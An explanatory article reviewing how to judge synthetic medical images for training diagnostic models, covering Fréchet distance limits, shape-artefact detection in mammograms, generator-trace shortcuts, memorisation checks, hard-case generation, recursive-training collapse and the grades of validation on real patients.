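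They then examined chest X-rays from a generative adversarial network, using measurements radiologists care about instead of Inception's features. The ratio of left to right lung size matched real patients well in the middle of the range, but the synthetic set lacked the extremes. An extreme ratio can indicate pneumonia, a collapsed lung or fluid, so the missing images were probably among the most useful for training. The typical heart size relative to the chest was also wrong in the synthetic images.

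Tam and Engelhardt propose a score that responds to more than the mean and covariance. For each feature $x$, it compares the average of a wave-like function in the two sets:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left|\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{iTx}-\mathbb{E}\,e^{iT\tilde x}\right|$$

$T$ is a small number that the developer chooses, and the final score is the average over all features. For the chest X-rays, this score was about five times the typical score from comparing real images with other real images. The Fréchet distance was only about twice its own baseline.

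The new score is now sensitive to extremes, but it doesn't fix the example above. With $T=1$, omitting the rare disease scores 0.012 and the brightness shift scores 0.059, so the generator that omits the disease still looks better. For hard cases, a developer would learn more by plotting each clinical measurement and counting how many real and synthetic images lie at the extremes.

### Which features to compare

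Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to replace Inception, which was trained on everyday photographs, with a network trained on medical scans. Nishankar's team cite a study by Woodland and colleagues that compared 16 generators on four kinds of medical image. Rankings based on features from networks trained on photographs were closer to experts' rankings, while those from networks trained on a large radiology collection were unstable.

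Nishankar and colleagues had more success with RadioDINO, a newer network trained without labels on the same radiology collection. They scored each brain slice by its distance from the average real slice. With RadioDINO's features, these scores separated real slices from the diffusion model's slices with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.555 for Inception. RadioDINO's features were also 1.4 to 1.8 times as sensitive to changes inside a tumour as to changes of the same size in healthy tissue, compared with about 1.05 times for Inception. How a network learns therefore seems to matter, as well as which images it learns from.

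Another option is to use radiomics, which are standard measurements of brightness and texture. Konz and colleagues' version of the Fréchet distance uses them, and Nishankar and colleagues report that it correlated strongly with radiologists' ratings of image quality.

None of this shows that images with better scores make better training data. Deo and colleagues, cited by Nishankar's team, found that most standard measures barely change when tumour boundaries are distorted, and that the rankings they give don't match how well segmentation models perform after training on the images. FDA scientists are still studying whether their own measures, described in *Beyond Fidelity*, predict a model's performance. Until somebody shows such a link, training a small model on each candidate set and testing it on real scans is a more reliable way to choose between generators.

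FID also depends on how many images the developer uses to calculate it. When Nishankar and colleagues varied the number of images twentyfold, FID changed by a factor of about 2.5, so scores from studies with different sample sizes aren't comparable.

### Misshapen breasts in synthetic mammograms

A set of synthetic images can also score well overall when some of its images have impossible anatomy. Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, looked for such images in two sets of synthetic mammograms. One set came from a diffusion model trained on Swedish patients and the other from a generative adversarial network trained on Vietnamese patients. Their FIDs were 22 and 43, within the usual range for synthetic medical images. Yet some images from the diffusion model had several nipples or sharp corners at the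 chest wall, and some from the adversarial network had a badly deformed breast.

The FDA team's program finds such images in four steps:

1. It traces the outline of the breast and measures how sharply the line turns at each point.
2. It divides the outline into 64 stretches and adds up the turning in each.
3. It counts how many stretches turn gently, moderately or sharply. A normal outline has one sharp turn at the nipple, so a second nipple changes the count.
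4. It gives the counts to an isolation forest, which makes random cuts through the data until each image is on its own. Unusual images need fewer cuts. The forest learns from real mammograms and then scores the synthetic ones.

The AUROC was 0.97 for the Swedish-trained set and 0.91 for the Vietnamese-trained one. Each figure comes from only 30 images, 20 of them chosen from the 10% that the program ranked most abnormal. Three imaging scientists provided the reference standard by comparing the images in pairs and picking the more misshapen one in each pair.

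The study doesn't establish how common these artefacts are. They were obvious in examples from the worst-ranked 1% of both sets, and still clear in examples from the next 9% of the Swedish-trained set. But the team selected these examples by hand, and some images would rank in the worst 1% even if all of them were good.

The paper uses a rate of 5% only as an assumption in an example, which concludes that the program would find artefacts 14 times faster than random checks. The calculation also assumes that about 70% of the flagged images have artefacts, but the 70% figure is how often the scientists picked a flagged image as the worse of a pair. A developer could estimate the true rate by checking a random sample by hand. If 300 images contained no artefacts, the rate would probably be below 1%.

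Deleting every synthetic image with a bad score would remove realistic hard cases along with the impossible anatomy. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the program on real mammograms, the ones it scored as most abnormal showed skin folds, missing nipples and outlines of the kind that surgical scars can cause. The program also checks only the outline of the breast, not the tissue inside, where the cancer would be.

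### A test from topology

Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (November 2026) described a new test published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues at three other universities developed the test by combining statistics with computational topology, which studies how the parts of a shape connect.

Topological comparisons of images usually begin with persistent homology. A program lowers a brightness threshold step by step and records when separate bright regions appear and merge. In a strip of five pixels with brightness 2, 9, 3, 7 and 1, one region appears when the threshold reaches 9 and another when it reaches 7. They merge at 3, so the fainter region has lasted for 4 units of brightness. Random noise tends to produce regions that disappear quickly. In a full image, the program also records holes.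 A statistical test can then compare these lifetimes in real and synthetic images.

Lifetimes stay the same when every pixel gets brighter by the same amount, so a test that used only lifetimes would ignore the harmless shift that raised the Fréchet distance above.

Gel's team applied their test to real and synthetic mammograms at different radiation doses. They want a clinical trial with synthetic data to reach the same conclusion as one with real people. This is a demanding standard, and Sizikova and colleagues agree that synthetic images need stricter evaluation for testing than for training. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a different statistical test that also revealed systematic gaps between real and synthetic medical images. The team behind that test designed a mathematical transformation that brings the two closer together.

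With enough images, though, almost any test will detect some difference. Deshpande and colleagues compared about 9,000 real and 9,000 synthetic mammograms from the Swedish pair. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of their shape measure was only 6.8 percentage points, but a gap that big would occur by chance with a probability of about $10^{-18}$. Tam and Engelhardt argue that what matters is whether the differences affect clinically relevant features. A developer of training data can reasonably accept a detectable difference in background texture, but not one in the appearance of the disease.

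### Learning the generator instead of the disease

Even background texture can do harm if it differs between healthy and diseased training images. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real healthy scans and 50 real diseased ones, and a developer adds 950 synthetic diseased scans to balance the two groups.

1. The generator leaves a faint trace in each image it makes, such as a checkerboard pattern or unusually even noise.
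2. In the training set, every scan with the trace is diseased, while 1,000 of the 1,050 scans without it are healthy.
3. Training strengthens whatever separates the two groups. The trace is more consistent than a subtle sign of disease, so the network comes to rely on it.
4. Scans of real patients don't have the trace, so the network tends to label them healthy.

A network that detected only the trace would catch 950 of the 1,000 diseased training scans with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. It would score about the same on test scans held back from the same mixture, but it would miss every real patient with the disease.

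The evidence that this could happen is indirect but fairly strong. RadioDINO's features separated real brain slices from generated ones that look much the same to a person, even though RadioDINO was not trained to tell them apart. Some of that separation may come from image processing, because the real slices were originally 240 pixels wide and the generated ones 256. But a diagnostic model can learn traces of resizing as easily as any other difference between the images. The movement monitors that Bricout and colleagues trained without added noise or blur probably learned a similar shortcut.

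Generating healthy scans as well can remove the link between the trace and disease, but only if synthetic scans make up the same share of the healthy scans as of the diseased ones. In this example, that would take 19,000 synthetic healthy scans. If the developer adds only 950, the trace still predicts disease, because half of the scans with it are diseased, compared with about 5% of those without it.

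Keeping the real and synthetic images apart takes less work. Moroianu and colleagues' best recipe did this by training on synthetic images of every class and then fine-tuning on real ones. All the images have the generator's trace in the first stage and none have it in the second, so the trace never distinguishes healthy patients from sick ones. Training on synthetic images alone, as Peng and colleagues did, has the same advantage. Neither approach helps if the generator leaves a different trace in each class, which could happen if it learned the rare disease from far fewer images.

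The developer can check for this shortcut by generating new healthy scans and running the finished model on them. If the model labels many of them diseased but does well on real healthy scans, it has probably learned the trace. For inserted lesions, the developer can instead test the model on healthy scans into which the same software has blended a patch of healthy tissue.

### Copies of real patients

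A generator can also match its training images too closely. If it has only a few examples of a disease, it can reduce its training error by memorising them, and some of its synthetic images will then be near copies of real patients' scans. This is a privacy problem because sharing the synthetic set would effectively share those scans.

Copying also reduces variety. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 images of a rare disease that are all near copies of the same 10 patients. The training set still shows the disease in only 10 people, each repeated about 100 times. The diagnostic model may learn the peculiarities of those 10 people, and giving the original scans more weight would have had much the same effect. Copying can also spoil a test. If the generator trained on patients who are also in the test set, near copies of them may end up in the diagnostic model's training data.

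Nishankar and colleagues measure copying by how close generated images are to real ones. Their threshold is the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. In their diffusion model's output, 1% of images were closer than this to a real image, compared with 48% of a fresh set of real slices.

The diffusion model's score of 1% is good evidence against wholesale copying. A generator that only reproduced training slices would score about 48%, because its output would be real slices, so a score of 1% suggests that copies make up at most about 2% of the model's output. But a low score doesn't mean the images are good. Synthetic chest CT slices and photographs of retinas both scored 0 in the same test because they look nothing like brain MRI. A high score is ambiguous too, since a perfect generator that copied no training slices would also score about 48%.

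To tell whether a generator produces realistic images or copies its training scans, a developer can set aside some patients' scans before training. The developer then checks whether each generated image is closest to a scan from a training patient or from one of an equal number of held-out patients. Without copying, about half the images should be closest to each group. If 700 of 1,000 are closest to a training patient's scan, the generator has probably memorised some of the training scans. The held-out scans have to come from different patients, because neighbouring slices of the same brain are nearly identical and would hide the copying.

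## Whether generated cases are difficult, and which cases they leave out

Realistic synthetic images that don't copy any real patient's images will still improve a model little if it already classifies them correctly. To check, a developer can test a model trained on real images on both the synthetic images and real images that weren't used in training, then compare the error rates. If the model misses 20% of real pneumonias but only 5% of generated ones, the generated ones are too easy.

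The size of that gap also says something about the generator. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use the inequality

$$|R_P(f) - R_G(f)| \le d_{TV}(P, G)$$

where $R_P$ and $R_G$ are a classifier's error rates on real and generated images. The distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any kind of image. A gap of 15 points therefore means that some kind of image is at least 15 points more common in one source than in the other. The converse doesn't hold, because equal error rates can hide large differences.

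The model in this test must not have been trained on the generator's output, as Peng and colleagues' pneumonia model was, because familiarity with that output would inflate its score. With only 50 images in each set and error rates near 30%, the difference between those rates would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A high error rate on synthetic images may only mean that their labels are wrong.

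### The trauma study

The fullest use of this test so far is on photographs rather than scans. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) wanted robots to recognise injuries after a disaster with many casualties. Their 362 "real" images showed 211 subjects, who were either medical manikins or actors with make-up wounds. The team had started with 566 images and removed those with ambiguous labels or poor quality, probably including some of the hardest.

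The five tasks were to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. For each task, 70% of the subjects went into training and the rest into testing. The team then used seven generation methods to expand every class to 2,000 training images:

- StyleGAN2, Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth learned from the training photographs and produced new ones.
- Img2Img, a version of it combined with DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter each started from a real photograph and varied it.
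- OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 worked from written prompts and never received the photographs.

The comparison was with AugMix, an ordinary augmentation program that blends randomly altered copies of a photograph. The score was macro-recall, the share of each class the model gets right, averaged over the classes.

None of the seven methods consistently beat AugMix. The main classifier used features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained network. It scored 82.5% on severe bleeding with gpt-image-1.5's pictures but 47.0% on torso injuries, where guessing scores 50%. On arm injuries, six of the seven methods beat AugMix, but the best score was only 44.1%, compared with 37.8% for AugMix and 33.3% for guessing.

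The team repeated the comparison with a classifier trained end to end. The table shows the difference from AugMix in percentage points, with the average of the five tasks in the last column.

| Method | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | -4.6 | +0.1 | -4.6 | -5.1 | -9.5 | -4.7 |
| DreamBooth | -8.2 | +0.1 | -2.8 | -2.6 | +2.3 | -2.2 |
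| StyleGAN2 | -7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | -20.5 | +5.3 | -2.2 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | -15.2 | -7.9 | -23.1 | -26.9 | +4.7 | -13.7 |
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | -3.6 | -4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img | -9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | -9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | -0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |

The verdict of "no consistent gain" is accurate, but all three methods that vary a real photograph beat AugMix on average, while the other four did worse. This pattern may not be reliable, because each task had a single test set of roughly 110 images and the published standard errors cover only the randomness of augmentation, not the choice of test subjects. When the team repeated the work on photographs of industrial welds, AugMix (80.5%) beat all five generators they tried (75.4% to 77.8%), including the three that vary real photographs.

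For the difficulty test, the team hand-picked about 50 images from each of five methods. They left out StyleGAN2, which had copied some training photographs, and Stable Diffusion, which often failed to show the right injury. Classifiers trained on real photographs augmented with AugMix had 11% to 45% higher recall on the synthetic images than on matched real ones. If those are percentage points, chance could explain the smallest gap but not the largest.

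The team probably widened the gap by hand-picking images that were coherent and clearly matched their labels, which favours obvious wounds. They acknowledge that this selection may bias the result. They also describe many of the generated casualties as unrealistically clean, without the bad lighting, dirt over the wound or awkward camera angles that make real photographs hard to read.

Easy images sometimes helped. Adding the hand-picked Img2Img images to the real ones, and applying AugMix to both, improved on AugMix alone in four of the five tasks. Doing the same with DreamBooth's images worsened results in four of the five.

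It is unclear how much of this carries over to scans. Zhang and colleagues note that medical images usually come from standard views, while their photographs varied in angle, lighting and background. They also ran each generator on standard settings instead of tuning it, and they caution against extending the result to all specialised fields. Their generators learned from about 250 photographs, whereas RoentGen-v2 learned from 66,000 X-rays. Running the difficulty test on RoentGen-v2's images would take little effort and would be more informative than the photograph results for anyone working on chest X-rays.

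### Aiming at a model's weak points

If a generator's ordinary output is too easy, a developer can steer it towards images that trouble the model. Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues, in *TSynD*, do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a grid of features and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They train the autoencoder without labels and then freeze it. While the classifier trains, the program does the following:

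1. It encodes a real training image, and may add random noise to the features.
2. It decodes the features and runs the classifier on the result several times, with different parts of the last layers switched off each time.
3. It measures how much the runs disagree.
4. It changes the features slightly in the direction that increases the disagreement, then goes back to step 2, for 50 or 100 rounds.
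5. It decodes the final features and adds the image to the training batch, under the original image's label.

Half of the images in each batch are real and half are altered. The program makes new altered images after every update because the classifier's weak points change as it learns.

The measure of disagreement is

$$U = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where $p$ is the set of class probabilities from one run, a bar means an average over the runs, and $H$ is entropy. With two classes, entropy is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split. Suppose two runs put the probability of pneumonia at 0.95 and 0.05. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each run alone has an entropy of only 0.29, so $U$ is 0.71. If both runs say 0.5, $U$ is 0. The measure therefore favours images that split the runs, which more training might settle, over images that leave every run undecided.

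Niemeijer and colleagues tested the method on six public collections of small medical images, using labels for only 1% or 10% of the training images. The table averages their accuracy figures over all six. "Random changes" means noise added to the features without steps 2 to 4.

| Test images | Labels used | Real images only | Random changes | TSynD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 64.4 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
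| Ordinary | 10% | 73.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| With added noise | 1% | 41.4 | 43.3 | 51.0 |
| With added noise | 10% | 51.7 | 50.5 | 56.8 |
| Altered to fool the classifier | 1% | 35.7 | 39.9 | 45.8 |
| Altered to fool the classifier | 10% | 29.1 | 33.7 | 53.0 |

With very few labels, changes aimed at weak points worked better than random changes on all six collections. They worked better on only three when 10% of the labels were used, and random changes were then slightly better on average. The targeted changes helped more clearly on degraded images, which is encouraging for noisy scans, although the noise in this test was much simpler than most scanner faults.

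The comparison with training on real images alone slightly favours TSynD, because the autoencoder had trained on the whole unlabelled collection and the plain classifier had not. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare disease. On the skin collection, every method scored between 65% and 67% on ordinary images, about what a model would score by labelling every image a common mole.

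TSynD also only alters existing images, which the paper lists as a limitation. It can make a known case harder, much as a developer could insert more of the lesions a model misses, but it isn't designed to produce a new kind of case.

Another approach is to generate images freely and then learn which to keep. A second network gives each synthetic image a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the main model does better on real validation images. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, found that a simple version of this method did no better than training without selection. With larger batches and more informative inputs to the second network, the method produced an average gain of 5.5% over that baseline. Their work isn't specific to medicine. A hospital would need hard cases among its validation images, or training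 would give more weight to synthetic images that help with ordinary patients.

### Borderline, mislabelled or impossible

TSynD assumes that an altered image keeps its label, but no step enforces this. The features can change so much that the image no longer shows pneumonia, in which case the label is wrong and the classifier's uncertainty is justified. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) makes the same point about edits meant to expose a classifier's weaknesses, noting that an edit that changes how the disease looks can trivially change the answer. The decoder can also produce anatomy that no patient has. The runs may disagree about these images too, simply because the classifier never trained on anything like them.

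The formula for $U$ doesn't fully solve this. Niemeijer and colleagues compared it with plain entropy, which also gives high scores to images for which every run produces an uncertain prediction. Their measure did better on retinal scans (89.6% against 82.9% with 10% of the labels), but entropy did better on a set of abdominal organs (73.5% against 68.1% with 1%). They acknowledge that neither measure cleanly separates a gap in the model's knowledge from ambiguity in the image.

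Radiologists can separate useful hard cases from mislabeled and borderline ones, at least on a sample. A developer could mix synthetic images that the model is uncertain about with real ones and ask several radiologists to read them without seeing the labels. If they agree that a synthetic image shows the disease, it is a useful hard case. If they agree that the disease is absent, the label is wrong. If they disagree, the image is probably borderline, and a label of "60% likely" would be more accurate than "diseased". The developer should discard any image with impossible anatomy.

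Software can remove impossible images with fewer resources. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) measured the generator's uncertainty, rather than the classifier's, as it converted CT scans taken without injected dye into images that look like scans taken with it. High uncertainty reliably flagged severe failures, but uncertainty did not distinguish well between good images. The measure would therefore help to remove impossible images, but it wouldn't establish whether a faint lesion is really there.

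Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) apply a much stricter test in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*. They call a synthetic case of disease invalid if most real patients who look like it are healthy. Suppose 1 patient in 50 has the disease, and some appearance is three times as common among diseased patients as among healthy ones. The odds of disease for patients with that appearance are then 3 to 49, so 94% of them are healthy and a synthetic case that looks like them is invalid, however realistic it is. They argue that a model doesn't need extra cases where the two groups separate clearly, and that the extra cases are invalid where the groups overlap.

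This proves less than the title suggests. The paper reports that real cases of the rarer class failed the same standard at rates of 18% to 84%. Real early cancers belong in a training set even if most patients with similar scans are healthy. The argument also doesn't hold when the model is too simple or has the wrong form for the true relationship. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) shows that good synthetic cases can then correct the order in which the model ranks patients, which moving a threshold can't do.

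Hassanat and colleagues advise checking synthetic cases against real patients withheld from the generator. Developers often check a synthetic case by finding its nearest real neighbour in the data that produced it, but that neighbour is usually one of the cases it was made from. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods for making extra cases, respectively, passed the check against the source data. None passed the check against withheld patients. These datasets were tables of numbers, so the failure rates may not apply to scans, but withholding patients is as easy with scans.

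### What a few cases cannot supply

Suppose one form of a disease accounts for 10% of its cases, and a hospital has only five cases. The chance that none of the five shows this form is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If none does, a generator fitted only to those cases cannot learn that the form exists. It might produce something similar by accident, but the developer would have no way to know it was worth keeping.

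Information theory states the limit exactly. If $\theta$ is the true variety of the disease, $D$ the real cases and $S$ the synthetic ones, then

$$I(\theta; D, S) = I(\theta; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much the data reveal about $\theta$. The two sides are equal because the program makes $S$ from $D$ and random numbers alone.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) applies this rule to augmentation, using series of measurements instead of images. Under the rule, any benefit must come from regularisation, smoothing that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Extra synthetic samples reduce random error but not the generator's own bias, so the benefit levels off.

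Kua and Song tested the same situation on images. They trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six datasets, including skin lesions and blood cells, and each generator learned only from the classifier's training set. Synthetic images raised accuracy in some combinations and lowered it in others. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were estimated to differ more from the real ones tended to help less. Ordinary alterations such as shifts and rotations also produced most of the largest gains, with the same number of training steps and no generator.

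Most generators use information from beyond the five cases, such as pre-training on millions of pictures, the physics of a scanner or a radiologist's description of a disease. The equation above then no longer applies, provided that the outside source contains what is missing and the generator can attach it to the correct label.

Both conditions are easiest to meet for ordinary anatomy. In *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training*, Rapuri and Ko (2026) trained an anatomical landmark detector on X-rays generated by a diffusion model. On real X-rays, it performed about as well as a detector trained on real ones. Every patient has those landmarks, so a generator can learn them from many examples. For head movement, physics meets the conditions because its equations describe movements that nobody has recorded. Haberl and colleagues' generated bone scans met them because the generator had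 learned metastases from a large hospital's patients.

Broad pre-training is a weaker source for rare disease. gpt-image-1.5 had learned from far more than 250 photographs, but its pictures still showed tidy, typical wounds. Clinical knowledge helps only with conditions that have been described, so PathoDraw can't be expected to find conditions unlike anything it draws. If the generator's pre-training images are available, a developer may do better to use them directly. Kua and Song cite two studies of everyday photographs in which real images retrieved from the pre-training collection matched or beat the synthetic ones.

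A developer can test whether a particular generator produces forms of a disease that were missing from its training data. The developer can remove every example of a known uncommon form before training the generator, then count how many synthetic images show that form. If none do, there is little reason to expect the generator to produce forms that nobody has described yet.

### Links that random corruption breaks

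Synthetic sets can also include every feature of real scans but not the relationships between those features. Bricout and colleagues cite a study of 2,141 people which found that younger patients move more in the scanner, as do people with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or schizophrenia. Simulated movement lacks this pattern because the program picks its severity at random for every scan.

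The starting scans aren't typical either. Bricout's team needed scans free of movement and kept only 449 of the 4,079 available. The people who lay still were probably older on average than the rest and less likely to have these conditions.

Breaking the link between age and movement is mostly an advantage when training a monitor. If younger people moved more in the training scans, the network could estimate movement partly from how young the brain looks. Bricout's network couldn't learn this shortcut because its training data had no such link. On real scans of people aged 5 to 21, it still detected the real decline in movement with age, estimating about 0.02 mm less for each year.

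The lost link does more harm when someone uses the corrupted scans to predict performance. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are children, 20% of children's scans and 5% of adults' scans have severe movement, and a diagnostic model is right on 90% of clean scans and 60% of scans with severe movement. Its accuracy is then 84% for children and 88.5% for adults. If a developer instead adds the same amount of movement to scans chosen at random, the model's accuracy is about 86% for both groups. A monitor that rejects scans with severe movement would reject four times as many scans from children as from adults, and the random test wouldn't show that either.

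A diagnostic model needs links that come from the disease itself, such as the widened duct that a pancreatic tumour can cause. Other links, such as restlessness in the scanner, come from the circumstances of the examination. A model that used restlessness to diagnose ADHD would fail on a child with ADHD who happened to lie still.

### Training on generated images repeatedly

Generators leave out some cases even when they are trained directly on patient data, and the losses can build up if their images are used to train later generators. Suppose a finding appears in one of 1,000 training images, and each generator produces every finding at exactly the rate in its training set. There is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 images won't include the finding, and generators trained on those images can't bring it back. The chance of losing it within four rounds is about 69%. Real generators probably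 lose rare findings faster, since they tend to produce too many typical images.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a series of chest X-ray generators, each after the first learning only from its predecessor's images. The Fréchet distance between generated and real X-rays rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Common findings such as an enlarged heart held fairly steady, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) declined markedly. The share of men rose from 53% to 70%.

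The paper's abstract lists effusions (fluid around the lungs) among the findings that vanish, but they stayed fairly stable in the X-ray images. The team also measured findings using a classifier's probabilities, so some of the decline may reflect blurrier images rather than fewer sick patients. Even so, the overall decline is clear, and it makes the generated images less useful as a source of hard cases.

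After one round, classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays performed worse than classifiers trained on 5,000 real ones. On a test set of 500 real X-rays, their AUROCs were 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement. This conflicts with the gains from RoentGen-v2, whose developers used far more images, checked them and finished training on real ones.

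Counting labels may not reveal the loss of rare cases. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator six times on small pictures of clothing, in which bags were the rare category. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A medical equivalent would be a set with many images labelled pneumonia but fewer and fewer that look like it.

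Making more synthetic images didn't help much. When He and colleagues increased the synthetic set fivefold by the fourth generation, the Fréchet distance was 172 instead of 192, and 74% of the patients were men either way. (Apparently similar runs elsewhere in the paper have distances of 98 and 116, so the exact values mean little.) Mixing in real X-rays worked better. With half the images real, the share of men stayed near its original level, and with three-quarters real, image quality and the spread of ages were best preserved. Filtering out poor synthetic images let a mixture with a quarter real X-rays approach the image quality of an unfiltered mixture with half real.

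He and colleagues' main experiment is a worst case because it discards the real scans, which developers can keep. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which models did not collapse when researchers kept all the data from previous rounds, or kept the real data and added only a small share of synthetic data. According to a review, *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, the danger arises mostly after more than three rounds. A developer who generates images once from real patients is well short of that. The risk is greater for a developer who downloads a public collection without knowing how many of its scans are synthetic. Permanent labels on synthetic images would provide that information.

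## Pooled results and how to test on real patients

Synthetic images have improved some diagnostic models on real scans, made no difference to others and harmed a few. To find the usual effect, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez systematically reviewed 160 studies (*JMIR AI*, October 2026). They searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025 that trained a model on synthetic images and measured its performance. About three-quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks and only 28 used diffusion models, so the results are mostly about an older technology.

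The table shows the median change when developers added synthetic images to real ones. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | +5.5% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

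These are relative changes, so a 5.3% gain in recall raises a recall of 80% to about 84%, and a 1.2% gain in Dice raises a score of 0.80 to about 0.81. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones, with a median loss in Dice of 10.2%.

### What the medians leave out

The reviewers couldn't calculate a proper pooled average because more than 80% of the studies gave incomplete information about sample size or uncertainty. Their medians therefore give a study with 30 test scans the same weight as one with 30,000, and a study that reported several comparisons can count several times. Each median also comes from a different set of comparisons, so the table doesn't describe one typical model that gained 5.3% in recall and 1.5% in specificity.

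Another problem is that the review compares synthetic images with the original real images, not with ordinary augmentation such as rotation or colour changes. In the Google DeepMind study of lymph node slides, random colour changes accounted for most of the improvement, so some of the review's gains might shrink if the baseline included ordinary augmentation.

None of the figures is specific to hard cases or monitors. If hard cases make up 5% of a disease's cases, recall can rise by 5.3% even if the model catches no more of the hard ones. The review covered models that support diagnosis or follow-up. It excluded images made by transforming an existing image, so it probably left out most of the simulated movement, pasted patches and damaged outlines that developers use to train monitors.

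The reviewers judged 60 of the studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise serious ones. Incomplete data and statistics were the biggest weakness. The 38% is a rough figure because the two reviewers gave the same rating only 55% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. A study could also be rated low risk despite some concerns in two of the seven areas, and the seven included whether the developers had kept the generator's data separate from the test data.

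### How selection could produce a gain

A team whose synthetic images don't help may never publish the result. Unlike the review by Finetti and colleagues, the *JMIR AI* review had no rule excluding failed attempts, but it left out preprints, and journals may be less likely to publish failures.

Suppose synthetic images have no effect at all on AUROC, and that chance makes each study's measured change vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6%. A test on 30 diseased and 30 healthy scans would give about that much variation if the AUROC is 0.85 and the scores of the two models are moderately correlated. If every team that measured an improvement published and every other team didn't, the median published change would be

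$$0.674 \times 6\% \approx 4.0\%$$

This equals the median gain in the review. Selection this extreme is unlikely, and many studies had larger test sets. If half of the failures also got published, the median would be 1.9%.

Researchers usually look for selection by checking whether small studies report bigger gains than large ones, because chance affects small studies more. Most of these studies didn't fully report the sample sizes and uncertainties needed for that check. The typical gain is probably smaller than the medians suggest, but the review can't show by how much. The losses from synthetic-only training don't rule out selection, since a team may be willing to report such a loss in a paper whose main result is a gain from mixing.

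### Four grades of test

The reviewers call for rigorous external validation, which is one of four grades of test. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | The model handles what the generator produces | Anything the generator gets wrong or leaves out |
| Held-out real scans from the same source | The model works on new patients at the same hospitals | Different scanners, patients and habits of labelling |
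| External patients | The model carries over to other hospitals | Recent changes in practice, and how staff respond to the output |
| Prospective use | The model works on patients as they arrive | Rare cases that didn't turn up during the study |

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) makes a serious argument for testing on synthetic data. Real test sets often contain too few members of small groups. One test set in the paper had only two older Black people, so a model's measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The paper's solution is to train a generator on the whole real test set, produce many more members of the small group and test the model on those. The generator learns from everyone how the features relate to each other, and applies this to the small group. In the paper's experiments, the resulting estimates were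 closer to the truth than estimates from the few real cases. The method also trains several generators and uses the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty.

The method was designed mainly for tables of data rather than scans, and it works only if the small group resembles the others in the ways that matter. A hip with Paget's disease is hard to read because its bone doesn't look like other bone. Several generators trained on the same ordinary hips would all get it wrong, and their outputs might still match closely.

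Synthetic tests are better for comparisons, such as measuring how quickly a monitor's score falls as blur increases. Sizikova and colleagues list this kind of trend testing among the uses of synthetic data.

Many studies reach the second grade. The Paris MRI monitor and Eckardt and colleagues' leukaemia classifier were both tested on real patients from the hospitals or collections that supplied the training data. Fewer studies reach the third grade, though the RoentGen-v2 team and Haberl and colleagues tested on patients from several outside hospitals. Scores can drop at this stage. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) give the examples of a coronary artery disease model whose AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.83 and a model for detecting kidney disease from heart tracings whose AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.861.

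In a prospective study, the developer fixes the model and its threshold in advance and runs it on new patients. At first the model can run silently, with doctors unaware of its output. Later, doctors act on the output, and the researchers measure whether care improves. The second stage matters because a model can rank patients well without helping any of them, as Aziz and colleagues stress. For example, a monitor might correctly flag a scan that the radiologist would have checked anyway.

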